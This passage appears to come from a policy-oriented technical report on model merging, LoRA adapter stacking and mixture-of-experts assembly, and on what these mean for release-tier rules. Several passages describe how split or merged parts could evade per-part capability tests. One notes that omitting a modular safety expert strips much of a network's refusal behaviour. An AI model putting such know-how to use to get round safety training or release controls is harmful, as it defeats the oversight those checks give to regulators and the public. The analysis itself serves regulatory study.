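The best merge scores 7 to 15 points below joint training. Model size has no consistent effect on this gap, which halves from the smaller to the larger CLIP model but grows slightly from T5-base to T5-large. TIES is better than task arithmetic in all four columns but was much worse on Llama 2. Lu and colleagues found merging very sensitive to its settings, so rankings of methods may not carry over from one model to another.

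Scores on the specialists' own tasks are weak evidence of generality, so Yadav and colleagues also tested their merged T5 models on six tasks that none of the fine-tuned models had trained on. Merging raised the score from 31.1 to 35.3 for T5-base and from 27.6 to 40.4 for T5-large. These are substantial gains in breadth, but the original T5 was poor at following a task it had not trained on, and current language models start from a much higher level.

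### Merging many models from a public repository

Most merging experiments use models fine-tuned on separate, well-defined tasks. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead used four language models and, for each, twelve public fine-tunes with overlapping or conflicting aims, as a builder would find in a repository. They merged 2 to 12 fine-tunes at a time and averaged the results over 16 general tests. Task arithmetic was the only basic method that reliably gave a noticeable improvement.

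| Base model | Base score | Best fine-tune | Merge of 12, against base | Merge of 12, against best fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3 | 50.4 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 59.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3 | 54.5 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | 58.1 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

Because the base models are also public, the gain from merging is the smaller of the last two columns, which never exceeds 0.9 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, a builder would do better to download the best fine-tune than to merge. If the best public model scores more than about a point below a release threshold on such tests, ordinary merging of this kind probably won't produce a model that exceeds it.

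An average can hide larger changes on individual tests, however. One method in the study, Iso-C, evens out the strength of the directions in the summed task vector. When Hitit and colleagues used it to merge all twelve versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the average score fell by 2.5 points, but the score on PROST, a test of physical reasoning, improved by 13%. A merged model could cross a threshold for one dangerous field while getting worse overall.

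Merging more models can improve general ability while preserving less of each specialist's own skill. Hitit and colleagues measured general ability and found that the average gain over the base rose from about zero with two models to 1.0 point with twelve. Single fine-tunes had usually damaged this ability, since fewer than half of them beat their base. Combining many fine-tunes probably cancels some of the damage and keeps whatever improvements they have in common. Yadav and colleagues measured how much of its own skill each specialist keeps. Every method did worse on this measure as they merged more tasks, with more task vectors competing for the same weights and sign conflicts becoming more frequent.

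Their study may also understate how well TIES works. Their formula divides the sum of agreeing changes by the total number of models, including those whose changes TIES discarded. In the example above, that would turn (0.3, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.3, 0.15, 0.05). They then scaled the result by only 0.1, a value they chose from their own trials, and the merged models barely differed from the base.

### Where interference appears, and searching for better recipes

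Interference varies across the parts of a network. In *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged one kind of component at a time in vision models. Interference was greatest in the multilayer perceptron layers, which transform each token's features separately, followed by the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. It was minimal in the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in a steady range.

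Errors also build up with depth, because each layer of a merged model receives its input from the merged layers below it and so works on features that none of the specialist models produced. *CrossMean* (Eliasof, 2026) addresses this by running some unlabelled examples through both the merged model and the specialists, then choosing each layer's weights so that its output on the merged features matches the specialist's output on the original ones. This improved on methods that take measurements only from the specialists, for five vision models and for BERT, an older language model.

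Such findings matter because C(S) refers to the best system a competent builder could make, and a builder can search for a good recipe. Hitit and colleagues note that Akiba and colleagues optimised merging strategies by evolutionary search in 2025. Such a search tests the model made by each recipe in a population, keeps the best recipes, and alters or recombines them to get the next generation. Testing takes most of the effort, so Qiu and colleagues train a predictor that needs little compute to discard weak recipes first. Their recipes specify which components to merge and which to keep apart. A small routing network then picks among the stored components for each input, so the result takes up more space than an ordinary merge.

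Lu and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new merging recipe based on earlier results, and let the merging method vary between blocks. Averaged over language, image and driving models, this preserved the component models' abilities 23.6% better than the standard methods. It used 64% less compute than fine-tuning.

### What a common base means for release tiers

A builder can merge fine-tuned models because each contains nearly everything in the base model. Yu and colleagues conclude from the small size of the weight changes that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the base model already had. On that view, the base model supplies the breadth of abilities, so concern about merged Llama fine-tunes should focus on the release of Llama itself.

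The arithmetic requires the models to share a base, but that base need not be broad. Ilharco and colleagues merged eight image models fine-tuned from CLIP and got a better image classifier that still couldn't hold a conversation. Merging can combine skills within the base's range, so a narrow base gives a more versatile but still narrow model. There is no sign that merging extends that range very far.

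Merging can also be combined with joining networks. LLaVA's second training stage changes the weights of its language model, which makes that model a fine-tune of its base. A builder could in principle merge it with a mathematics fine-tune of the same base and then reattach the vision encoder. The result would draw on three published artifacts, but the language base would still provide most of its breadth.

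The more awkward case for a tier rule is a developer who withholds a general base and publishes narrow fine-tunes of it. Each might pass, because fine-tuning on one task often damages other skills. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, the smaller CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet, a broad test of object recognition, fell from 63.4% to an average of 48.2% after fine-tuning on one of the eight tasks. (The larger model lost only 2.9 points.) Task arithmetic needs the base's weights, but averaging doesn't. Suppose that n fine-tunes each lie at distance r from the base and that their task vectors are at right angles. Then the distance from the base to their average is

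‖(τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n‖ = r/√n

The average of sixteen fine-tunes is only a quarter as far from the unpublished base as each fine-tune is. This distance is calculated rather than measured, and weights close to the base's may not restore all of its skills. But it suggests that a regulator should treat releasing a narrow fine-tune of a general model as close to releasing the general model itself, unless the publisher can show otherwise. Some developers try to make released weights hard to merge, which would make the base harder to recover this way.

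### Merging across architectures

If builders could merge unrelated models, control over a base model would matter less. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such merging by transferring weights from language models with 7 or 8 billion weights into models with 1 billion. Because the two networks have layers of different sizes, the method must first match their corresponding units.

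It runs the same texts through both models and records how strongly each unit responds. It then uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets at the lowest total cost, where a pair of units costs less the more closely their responses correlate. This gives a matrix Q that expresses each unit of the small model as a weighted mix of units in the large one. A second round of matching does the same for whole layers. For one pair of layers, the large model's weight matrix W becomes

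Q_out W Q_inᵀ

which has the dimensions of the small model's layer. Cui and colleagues add up these matrices over the matched layers and blend the result into the small model, but only at its most active units. Finally, they can train the small model's own weights further while holding the transferred part fixed.

The gains were mostly small. With merging and extra training, average accuracy rose from 38.4% to 39.3% on Indonesian tests, from 25.3% to 27.4% on Cantonese tests and from 46.3% to 47.9% on medical tests. Accuracy on school mathematics in Thai rose much more, from 50% to 64% with merging alone and to 72% after further training.

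A comparison of source models raises doubts about how much knowledge merging transfers. On a Malay exam with five categories, the small model averaged 41.7%. After merging with a general Llama of 1 billion weights and further training, it averaged 45.9%. Using a source with 8 billion weights instead gave 46.5%, and one with 32 billion gave 46.9%. About four-fifths of the largest gain therefore appeared without a large source model. The best results also came when the transferred weights made up only about 5% to 15% of the blend, and larger shares lowered several scores.

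Cui and colleagues show that a merge can help without a common base, since one of their sources was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the targets were Llama models. A rule that tracked only the descendants of each base would miss such a merge. But every model they used was already a broadly trained language model. They also compare the merged model with the small target, whereas the relevant comparison for a release rule is with the best single part. That part is the 7- or 8-billion-weight source, which anyone can already download and is very probably stronger than the merged model. The builder mainly gains a slightly better model that runs on cheaper hardware.

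## Stacking low-rank adapters

Someone who fine-tunes an open language model can publish just the changes instead of the full weights. The usual format is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a small file that other users apply to their own copy of the base model. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of LoRAs on Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. An adapter is in effect a compressed task vector, so a builder can apply several to one base model and hope to combine their skills.

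### The low-rank update

A layer of a language model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W. LoRA training leaves W unchanged, learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W is n × m, then B is n × r and A is r × m. The number r is the adapter's rank, often 8 or 16. A reduces the input to r numbers and B turns those into a correction to the output, so the adapter can change the layer's output along only r directions. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the sizes are:

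- Full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights
- Adapter: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights

The adapter is 128 times smaller. A user can also compute BA once and add it to W permanently, so the model runs as fast as it did without the adapter.

An adapter does nothing without its base model, because BAx is only a correction to the layer's original output Wx, and the input x comes from the base model's earlier layers.

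### Three ways to use several adapters

The simplest way to stack adapters is to add their updates, giving W + B₁A₁ + … + BₖAₖ, usually with each update scaled down. This needs no data or training.

LoraHub, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns how much of each adapter to use. It picks a random set of adapters, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights until the combined model does well on a few examples of the new task. The search only tries out weights and compares scores, which makes it cheaper than ordinary training. Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, write LoraHub's combined update as

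(w₁B₁ + … + wₖBₖ)(w₁A₁ + … + wₖAₖ)

With two adapters, multiplying this out gives four products. Two of them, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, pair matrices from different adapters that were not trained together.

LoraHub keeps its weights fixed for a whole task, whereas Dhasade and colleagues choose adapters for each question. They collect example tasks, each with at most 200 labelled questions, and find the best adapter for each task. A text-matching model then finds the three tasks most similar to an incoming question, and the system adds the corrections from their adapters, giving closer matches more weight. The system needs no further training, unlike networks of expert modules with a trained router.

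### Rank and interference

Adding k updates of rank r is the same as applying one larger adapter, because the thin matrices can be placed side by side:

B₁A₁ + … + BₖAₖ = [B₁ … Bₖ] [A₁; …; Aₖ]

The semicolons mean that the A matrices are stacked vertically. The left factor has only kr columns, so the sum has rank at most kr, and less if the adapters share directions. Ten adapters of rank 16 can therefore change a layer's output along at most 160 directions out of 4,096. A stack has the same form as an adapter that a single developer could have trained.

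The main difficulty is that all the adapters respond to every input, including inputs meant for one of the others. Take two adapters of rank 1, b₁a₁ᵀ and b₂a₂ᵀ, where a₁ and a₂ have length 1. For the input a₁, which the first adapter is meant to handle, the total correction is

b₁ + (a₂ᵀa₁) b₂

The second term is interference, and it is zero only if a₁ and a₂ are at right angles. If their overlap is 0.3, the second adapter adds 30% of its full correction where it isn't wanted. Nine such adapters with similar outputs would add 2.7 times a full correction and could easily outweigh the right one. Full task vectors interfere too, but a low-rank adapter concentrates its effect in a few directions, so an overlap can do a lot of damage. In image generation, *SDO* (2026) finds that conflict is limited among two or three adapters and that combining four or five is harder.

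### Performance on new tasks

Several experiments suggest that stacks can handle tasks that none of their adapters was trained for. Dhasade and colleagues trained one adapter for each of 48 language tasks, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They then removed the adapter for the task they were testing. Their system reached 88.4% of the removed adapter's score with three adapters and 81.8% with only the closest one. When they replaced their own adapters with 1,567 public ones, it reached 85.7%.

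These percentages overstate the adapters' contribution, because a base model with no adapter doesn't score zero. In Liu and colleagues' tests, which used a newer Llama, the base model alone reached 71% of the score of an adapter trained for the task. The 48 tasks also include several that involve translation or turning structured data into text, so removing one adapter probably left others trained on similar tasks in the pool. Still, three adapters did better than one, which would be hard to explain if stacking only caused interference.

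*Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression* (2026) reports similar results for vision. Its merged adapters averaged 95.1% on ten tasks they had trained for and 87.1% on ten they hadn't, compared with 82.4% and 76.8% for task arithmetic. *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Adsul, Devarangadi and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains, but against a weak baseline. It combined adapters from 22 datasets and scored 71% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 78% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The adapters trained for those tasks scored only 46% and 52%. Both tests offer two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%, and the comparison mostly shows that something was wrong with the single adapters.

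Liu and colleagues ran the most realistic test. They gathered 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tried to improve the model on 62 tasks, using 100 examples per task. They also tested training a new adapter on the same examples, since anyone who has them can do that. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the public adapters alone and with the new adapter added to the pool.

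| Method | Public adapters only | New adapter added |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging 30 adapters | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| Arrow, which chooses adapters by input | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| LoraHub | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| Liu and colleagues' own method | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| The same method, with random numbers in place of the public adapters | – | 67.2 |

The base model scored 46.7 and the new adapter alone scored 65.7. The best stacks of public adapters were therefore much better than the base model but hardly better than one small adapter that a builder could train. Once the new adapter was in the pool, replacing the public adapters with random numbers made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra adapters mainly helped prevent overfitting, in which the model learns accidental features of its few training examples.

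They also found conditions under which real skills transfer. When they replaced the public adapters with ones they had trained for the other 61 tasks, the stacks did consistently better. As they excluded more of the most relevant adapters, the gain shrank to about what random numbers gave. Transfer evidently depends on having an adapter for a very similar task. For most of the 62 tasks, even a pool of nearly a thousand adapters rarely had one that helped.

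### Combining facts from two adapters

A stack might also solve a problem that needs something from each adapter. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs*, argue that this mostly fails unless the adapters' training data already contains examples of the target task. Their theory concerns a very simple language model with one layer, in which training changes only the output matrix. Suppose an adapter changes one fact, such as whom Anna is married to. Let φ be the list of numbers that the model computes for the prompt "Anna, spouse". The smallest update that changes the answer is

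ΔW = (new answer − old answer) φᵀ / ‖φ‖²

where each answer is a list with a 1 in that answer's position and zeros elsewhere. This update has rank 1 and takes effect to the extent that a prompt resembles φ.

Suppose a second adapter stores where people live, and a user asks where Anna's spouse lives. The prompt partly resembles both "Anna, spouse" and the prompts behind the second adapter, so the model raises the scores of the spouse and of various places. It doesn't look up the spouse and then the spouse's home. Changing the weights on the two adapters doesn't help, because the question doesn't name the spouse and so doesn't identify which of the stored homes is the right one.

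Real models have dozens of layers and could in principle do one lookup after the other, so Chen and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 70 billion weights. One adapter learned who was married to whom, and another learned where the spouses lived. The facts were false or invented, so the models couldn't already know them. With only these two adapters, accuracy on questions about where a person's spouse lived stayed below 10%, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

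Accuracy rose sharply when both adapters had also been trained on worked examples of the same two-step reasoning applied to other people. The table shows percent accuracy on questions that use real names and places with shuffled facts.

| Added to each adapter's own facts | 3 billion weights | 14 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Two-step questions and answers without the reasoning | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
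| Worked examples, in the spouse adapter only | 9.8 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| Worked examples, in the home adapter only | 10.8 | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| Worked examples, in both | 73.5 | 94.1 | 90.3 |
| Worked examples with other pairs of relations, in both | 43.1 | 92.2 | 87.9 |

In the last row, the worked examples paired each relation with a different one than the test questions did, such as where someone's spouse had studied. So the adapters needed practice with the form of the reasoning, but not with the exact question. Worked examples helped much less with invented people and places than with familiar ones.

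Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in mathematics. They trained one adapter on school word problems and another on the same problems with an added clause, then tested the pair on problems with two added clauses. Averaging the adapters raised a small general model's accuracy from 5% to 10%, but lowered that of a 7-billion-weight mathematics model from 68% to 34%. The mathematics model normally solves problems partly by writing code, and training the adapters on plain-English solutions probably suppressed that better method.

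Chen and colleagues concentrated on averaging and Arrow, neither of which uses examples of the new task. They acknowledge that Prabhakar and colleagues improved results on hard word problems by learning how much of each adapter to use, but those problems mainly changed the numbers in familiar questions. They report that this kind of training helped little on their own two-step questions. The theory doesn't rule out success with real models, and the worked-example results show that it is possible. But the theory explains quite well why independently published adapters rarely combine in this way.

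### Keeping skills, and composing them

Most newer methods try to stop a stack from losing the skills it already has. READ, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, puts a small matrix G between the stacked factors:

ΔW = [B₁ … Bₖ] G [A₁; …; Aₖ]

If G is the identity matrix, this is plain addition. Other entries let one adapter's output respond to what another adapter picks out of the input. When a new adapter is added, READ freezes everything already in the stack and trains only the entries that feed the new adapter's output. The new adapter can use what the old ones pick out, but what it picks out can't affect their outputs.

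READ also puts every adapter into a standard form first. Doubling B and halving A leaves an adapter's effect unchanged, but it changes any product that combines one of these matrices with a matrix from another adapter. Li and colleagues found that such equivalent rewritings shifted scores by 2.8 points on average, and that the standard form reduced the shift to 0.7.

READ was tested on stacks of up to six skills, on two models with 3 and 4 billion weights. It averaged 0.774, compared with 0.702 when the best of fourteen other methods was picked separately for each stack. Plain task arithmetic averaged 0.458, LoraHub 0.504, and the null-space method that did so well on vision 0.497. READ won 24 of 32 comparisons, and all eight losses were on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

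However, READ trains on examples from every task in the stack each time it adds a skill, while most competing methods don't train at all. When Li and colleagues varied the standard form and the direction of the links but kept this training, average scores stayed within 0.017 of one another, so the extra training probably accounts for most of READ's lead. People who download others' adapters will seldom have the training data, and anyone who did could train one adapter on all of it. The tests also cover only classification tasks for which the stack had an adapter, so they show that a stack can retain skills but provide little evidence about new ones.

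*LatentSkill* (2026) comes closer to testing composition. It trains a network to turn a written description of a skill into an adapter, and tests the adapters in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. It combines an adapter for examining objects under a lamp with one for picking things up and putting them down. All 31 test episodes were lamp tasks, 13 in familiar rooms and 18 in new ones.

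| Adapters used | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp adapter alone | 8 of 13 | 13 of 18 |
| Both, added directly | 9 of 13 | 11 of 18 |
| Both, with shared instructions included once | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

The best combination solved every episode the lamp adapter solved, plus four more. If combining had no real effect, all four changes would be improvements by chance one time in sixteen, and choosing the best of three merging methods makes a lucky result more likely. The lamp adapter was also made for this chore, so the experiment shows at most that adding a second skill can improve the first.

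Direct addition may have done worse because the household adapters are nearly alike, so adding them partly repeats the same correction and makes it too strong. With a single adapter, success in new rooms rose from 47% to 71% at half strength but fell to 8% at 1.2 times full strength.

### Moving an adapter to a related model

An adapter learns to correct the inputs that its base model produces. Further training of the base model changes those inputs, so the correction no longer fits. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair adapters made for Qwen2.5, a text model, so that they work on its vision-language relative, Qwen2.5-VL. Both models have about 7 billion weights.

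They run the same 461 text sequences through both models and record the inputs to corresponding layers. Regression then finds a matrix T that converts the new model's inputs, X_new, into approximately the old model's:

X_new T ≈ X_old

Replacing A with ATᵀ makes the adapter process the new inputs roughly as it processed the old ones. The same T works for every adapter moved between these two models. Dinh and colleagues then train the moved adapter on the target task and save it as an ordinary adapter for Qwen2.5-VL.

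The moved adapters averaged 83.3% accuracy on ten text tasks, compared with 82.2% for adapters trained from a random start. This small gain is hard to attribute to the reused skills because the moved adapters often had different ranks from the new ones. Dinh and colleagues trained on every target task, used one adapter at a time and tested only one pair of closely related models.

GRAFT therefore makes an adapter less dependent on one exact set of base weights, but the adapter still needs a capable base model. A regulator who tested a text adapter only on the base model named in its description could miss what it does on a related model. However, the adapter would rarely be what makes the combined model general, because the receiving model is already general.

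### Collecting skills or widening the model

Independently published adapters mostly give a model known skills. They help with new tasks that are close to the ones they were trained on, but a builder with 100 examples and the base model can usually do as well by training a new adapter. Withholding one more adapter would therefore achieve little, unless its training examples were secret or very hard to produce. For most stacks, testing each adapter on its base model should show a regulator roughly what the stack can do.

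That approach could fail badly with adapters designed to work together. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training on shared worked examples raised a pair of adapters' score from 7.8% to 94.1% on questions that needed facts from both. A developer who wanted to split a capability could train a family of adapters this way, and each would fail the combined task alone because it lacked some of the facts. The shared training examples would be good evidence of the plan, but Liu and colleagues found that public adapters come with little information about how they were trained.

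## Assembling separately trained expert modules into one network

Merging and adapter stacking apply every skill to every input, so the skills interfere. A mixture-of-experts network reduces this interference by keeping skills in separate expert modules. Each layer of a language model normally has one attention block and one feed-forward block, also called a multilayer perceptron. A mixture-of-experts layer has one attention block, several feed-forward blocks (the expert modules), and a router that picks which experts process each token.

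### How the router chooses

The router holds one list of numbers, rᵢ, for each expert. When a token with features x arrives, the router gives expert i the score sᵢ = rᵢ · x and keeps the k highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the experts for mathematics, code, news and general text score 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, and k, the number of experts that run, is 2. The mathematics expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the code expert 0.27, and the other two don't run. Each layer has its own router, so one token can go to different experts in different layers.

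Developers usually train all the experts and the router together, and the resulting experts rarely specialize in a useful way. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that they tend to handle features such as prepositions and punctuation. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered an ordinary mixture-of-experts model's score on that subject by about 10 points. A developer who wants experts that correspond to subjects has to train for that.

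### Branch-Train-MiX

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and trained each separately, one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then combined the copies and the original model into one network, keeping the four sets of feed-forward blocks as separate experts and averaging the attention blocks and all other weights. Finally, they added a router and trained the whole network on 80 billion tokens drawn from all the sources.

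The joined network averaged 47.9 across mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and exam questions, compared with 40.7 for the original Llama and 44.5 for a single model trained on the same data. The mathematics and code specialists had lost much of their general knowledge during training, scoring 37.1 and 29.9 on the TriviaQA quiz, compared with 58.5 for the original. The joined network recovered this knowledge, probably because it still contained the original's blocks and had trained on general text again.

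The final stage took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, or 7% of the compute used to train the original Llama. In shorter runs, freezing the experts during this stage made almost no difference to the average score, so the stage mostly trained the router and repaired the averaged weights. But it used the training data for every expert, which someone who has only downloaded the experts won't have.

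### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), removes this requirement. It is meant for organisations such as hospitals that want to contribute to a shared model but can't share their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the procedure:

1. The organiser trains a public model and gives it to every data owner. Ai2's has 7 billion weights and trained on 1 trillion tokens.
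2. Each owner builds a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward blocks. One copy, the anchor, stays frozen, and so do the attention blocks. The owner trains the other copy on private data, using 50 billion tokens in Ai2's experiments.
3. The owner also trains one row of the router, rᵢ. It starts as the average of the embeddings of 1,000 of the owner's documents, so it already points towards their subject.
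4. Anyone can then place the experts side by side and stack their rows to form a complete router.

No one has to average anything, because every expert trained with the same attention blocks. The weak point is the router. Each row has trained only against the anchor's row, so nothing has settled which of two private experts should take a token. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias bᵢ to each private expert's score, and the router prefers that expert to the anchor only if

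rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

They can also train the router after joining the modules, on 5 billion tokens of public text. For this step, each owner picks public documents that resemble their private ones.

Deleting an expert's blocks and its row removes both the expert and the influence of its data, since those data trained no other expert. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. Publishing an expert leaks a little of its data. An extraction attack recovered 0.7% of sampled mathematics documents from the joined model, compared with 0.1% from a public model that was not trained on them.

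The full model has eight experts and 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for each token. Shi and colleagues simulated the private data with seven collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. They ran most of their comparisons on a smaller version with the public model and three private experts.

| Model | Four experts, 24 tasks | Eight experts, 31 tasks |
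|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 | 41.8 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 39.6 | – |
| Branch-Train-MiX, final stage on public data only | 40.0 | – |
| Averaging the specialists' outputs | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo without extra router training | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| One mixture trained on all the data, same compute | 46.3 | – |
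| One mixture trained on all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 | – |

Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the averages in their tables work out to gains of 30% with four experts and 24% with eight. Those gains are still large, though much of the improvement comes from having a specialist available for each test. Choosing the best separate model for each group of tasks would give an average of 51.8, only 0.6 below the full FlexOlmo.

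FlexOlmo scored 60.4 on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, while no separate model scored above 56.5. It also beat every separate model on the harder MMLU-Pro and on college admission questions, but did worse than the specialists at mathematics, poetry and code. Joining experts therefore appears to add some breadth that none of the parts had, and more than Hitit and colleagues got from merging public fine-tunes.

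### What one expert can do alone

Like an adapter, an expert's feed-forward blocks cannot work on their own, because they need attention blocks and embeddings. Ai2 publishes each expert together with the anchor as a two-expert model, in which about 7.3 billion of the 11.6 billion weights come from the public model.

It therefore matters a lot which version someone tests, because a narrow expert has most of a general model's ability once the anchor is attached. The specialists in the table above are ordinary models that Shi and colleagues trained on each collection without an anchor, according to the model card for Ai2's *Flex-public-7B-1T*. The news specialist, for example, scored only 36.4 on MMLU. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested the published two-expert models, which include the anchor, and the one for news scored 53.9.

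Pirchert and colleagues also joined all seven published parts without training the router. On six groups of general tests the network averaged 45.5, which is worse than the 47.8 they measured for the mathematics expert and anchor alone. Ai2 gives an even less flattering figure for its released seven-part model, which averaged 39.3 over the full set of tasks, below the public model's 42.4. (This is hard to square with the 51.3 that Shi and colleagues report for eight experts. The number of active experts may explain it, because on five of the six general groups Ai2's scores nearly match those that Pirchert and colleagues got with all seven active.)

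After router training, the same seven parts averaged 52.0, nearly 13 points more than when first joined. The training took at most about 1.4% of the compute used to train the public model. As with GLM-5.2 and its borrowed encoder, testing the parts as first joined gave only a lower limit on what they could achieve with a little more training.

Ai2 held back one part, the educational-text expert. The trained network averaged 52.4 with that expert, only 0.4 points more than without it. The other experts evidently covered most of what it offered, at least on these tests.

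### Successors in 2026

Full-size experts make the joined network very large. FlexMoRE (Pirchert and colleagues) subtracts the anchor from each expert and keeps only a low-rank approximation of the difference. Each expert becomes something like an adapter that the router can switch on. This cut the seven-part network from 33.3 to 10.8 billion weights and raised its average score on the general tests from 45.5 to 47.2.

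The improvement may come more from the anchor than from the experts. Shrinking an expert moves it back towards the public model, and the best version kept less than 0.1% of the news expert. Even that version scored slightly below the mathematics expert and anchor together. Pirchert and colleagues didn't train the router or test news writing, poetry or code, so the experts might look more useful in a fuller comparison.

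According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the Danish project behind this work wants users to download only the modules for the languages and subjects they need and run them together on their own hardware. Projects of this kind intend for people outside the project to reassemble the modules.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. The researchers started from a finished 7-billion-weight chat model and added four experts one at a time.

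| Experts added so far | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.9 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Code | 42.3 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Tool use | 46.5 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Each expert raises the score in its own domain and mostly has little effect on the others, which merging rarely achieves. Replacing the code expert with a better one added 16.5 points on code and changed no other score by more than 2 points. The complete network scored close to the 50.5 of a single model retrained on everything. The main loss was in chat, where the score fell from 48.9 to 38.7.

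The last row shows a problem with relying on tests of the complete network. The safety expert adds 19 points to the safety score and almost nothing to the other skills, so a user who leaves it out gets a network that keeps its skills in mathematics, code and tool use but loses much of its tendency to refuse.

Training for these later stages requires more coordination than FlexOlmo. When Morrison and colleagues froze the embeddings and the output layer, the tool-use expert failed to learn the new symbols for calling a tool and scored 20.3 instead of 46.4. They therefore let the shared layers change, especially during reinforcement learning, and averaged them afterwards. Each expert also had to be trained on a common set of general examples. Without them, the mathematics expert's overall score was 25.8 rather than 36.8. The router then needed a sample from every expert's training data, though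 5% was enough. If the developer replaces the anchor, all the experts need retraining.

### Parts designed to fit and parts that happen to fit

Contributors to FlexOlmo need not know of one another, because they all train their experts to fit the same anchor, which lets the experts fit together. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of this coordinated training by leaving it out. The four-expert network's score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, below the 42.5 of the mathematics specialist alone. The gain from joining, G(S), was therefore 4.2 points with coordinated training, and there was no gain when the experts shared only a starting point.

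But that test allowed no further training. Morrison and colleagues also joined experts that had trained as separate models, as in Branch-Train-MiX, and then trained a router. This network scored 46.7, only 2.4 points below the one whose experts had trained beside an anchor. Averaging the separately trained models' weights gave 6.5. So parts from one base can work together fairly well even if nobody designed them to, provided the builder has suitable data to train a router.

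Unrelated models are harder to join because their weights don't correspond, which is why *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) calls direct merging across model families ill-posed. *Symphony-MoE* (2025) describes a way to join models that were not built as a set. It fuses their shared layers, picks one of the already trained models as the anchor, and reorders the units in the other models' feed-forward blocks so that they respond to sample texts as the anchor's do. The samples come from the training data of every model involved, so here too the builder needs more than the weights.

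A regulator could look for traces that distinguish the two kinds of parts. FlexOlmo experts have attention blocks numerically identical to the anchor's, and a router row that a standalone model would not need. Two independently trained models would never match this way by accident. Such a match is good evidence that the files will join, but weak evidence that one actor planned the whole, because anyone can download Ai2's anchor and train a compatible expert. A careful actor could also avoid these traces by training separate models from a common base and accepting a performance loss of perhaps a few points.

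EMO shows how cleanly a network could be split if it were trained for that purpose. Wang and colleagues trained one network on 1 trillion tokens, with 128 experts in each layer, and restricted all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts. Groups of experts specialised in subjects such as mathematics or code without anyone labelling the data. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered the score on the chosen subject by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3.

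Wang and colleagues want to save memory, but a developer could use the same design to publish a general model as a series of subject models. Each would work alone, though it would probably score lower outside its subject. A builder who collected enough of them to cover all 128 experts in every layer could reassemble the original network with no loss, because the weights would be unchanged. A regulator who compared the files would notice that their attention blocks were identical.

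## Distilling several narrow teachers into one student

Distillation copies only a model's behaviour, whereas merging, adapter stacking and expert modules carry weights from the parts into the finished model. A builder runs a student model and one or more teacher models on the same inputs and trains the student until its outputs resemble theirs. The student doesn't need to contain any of the teachers' weights, so the models can have different architectures. A defence that makes a published model's weights hard to merge doesn't stop anyone from using that model as a teacher.

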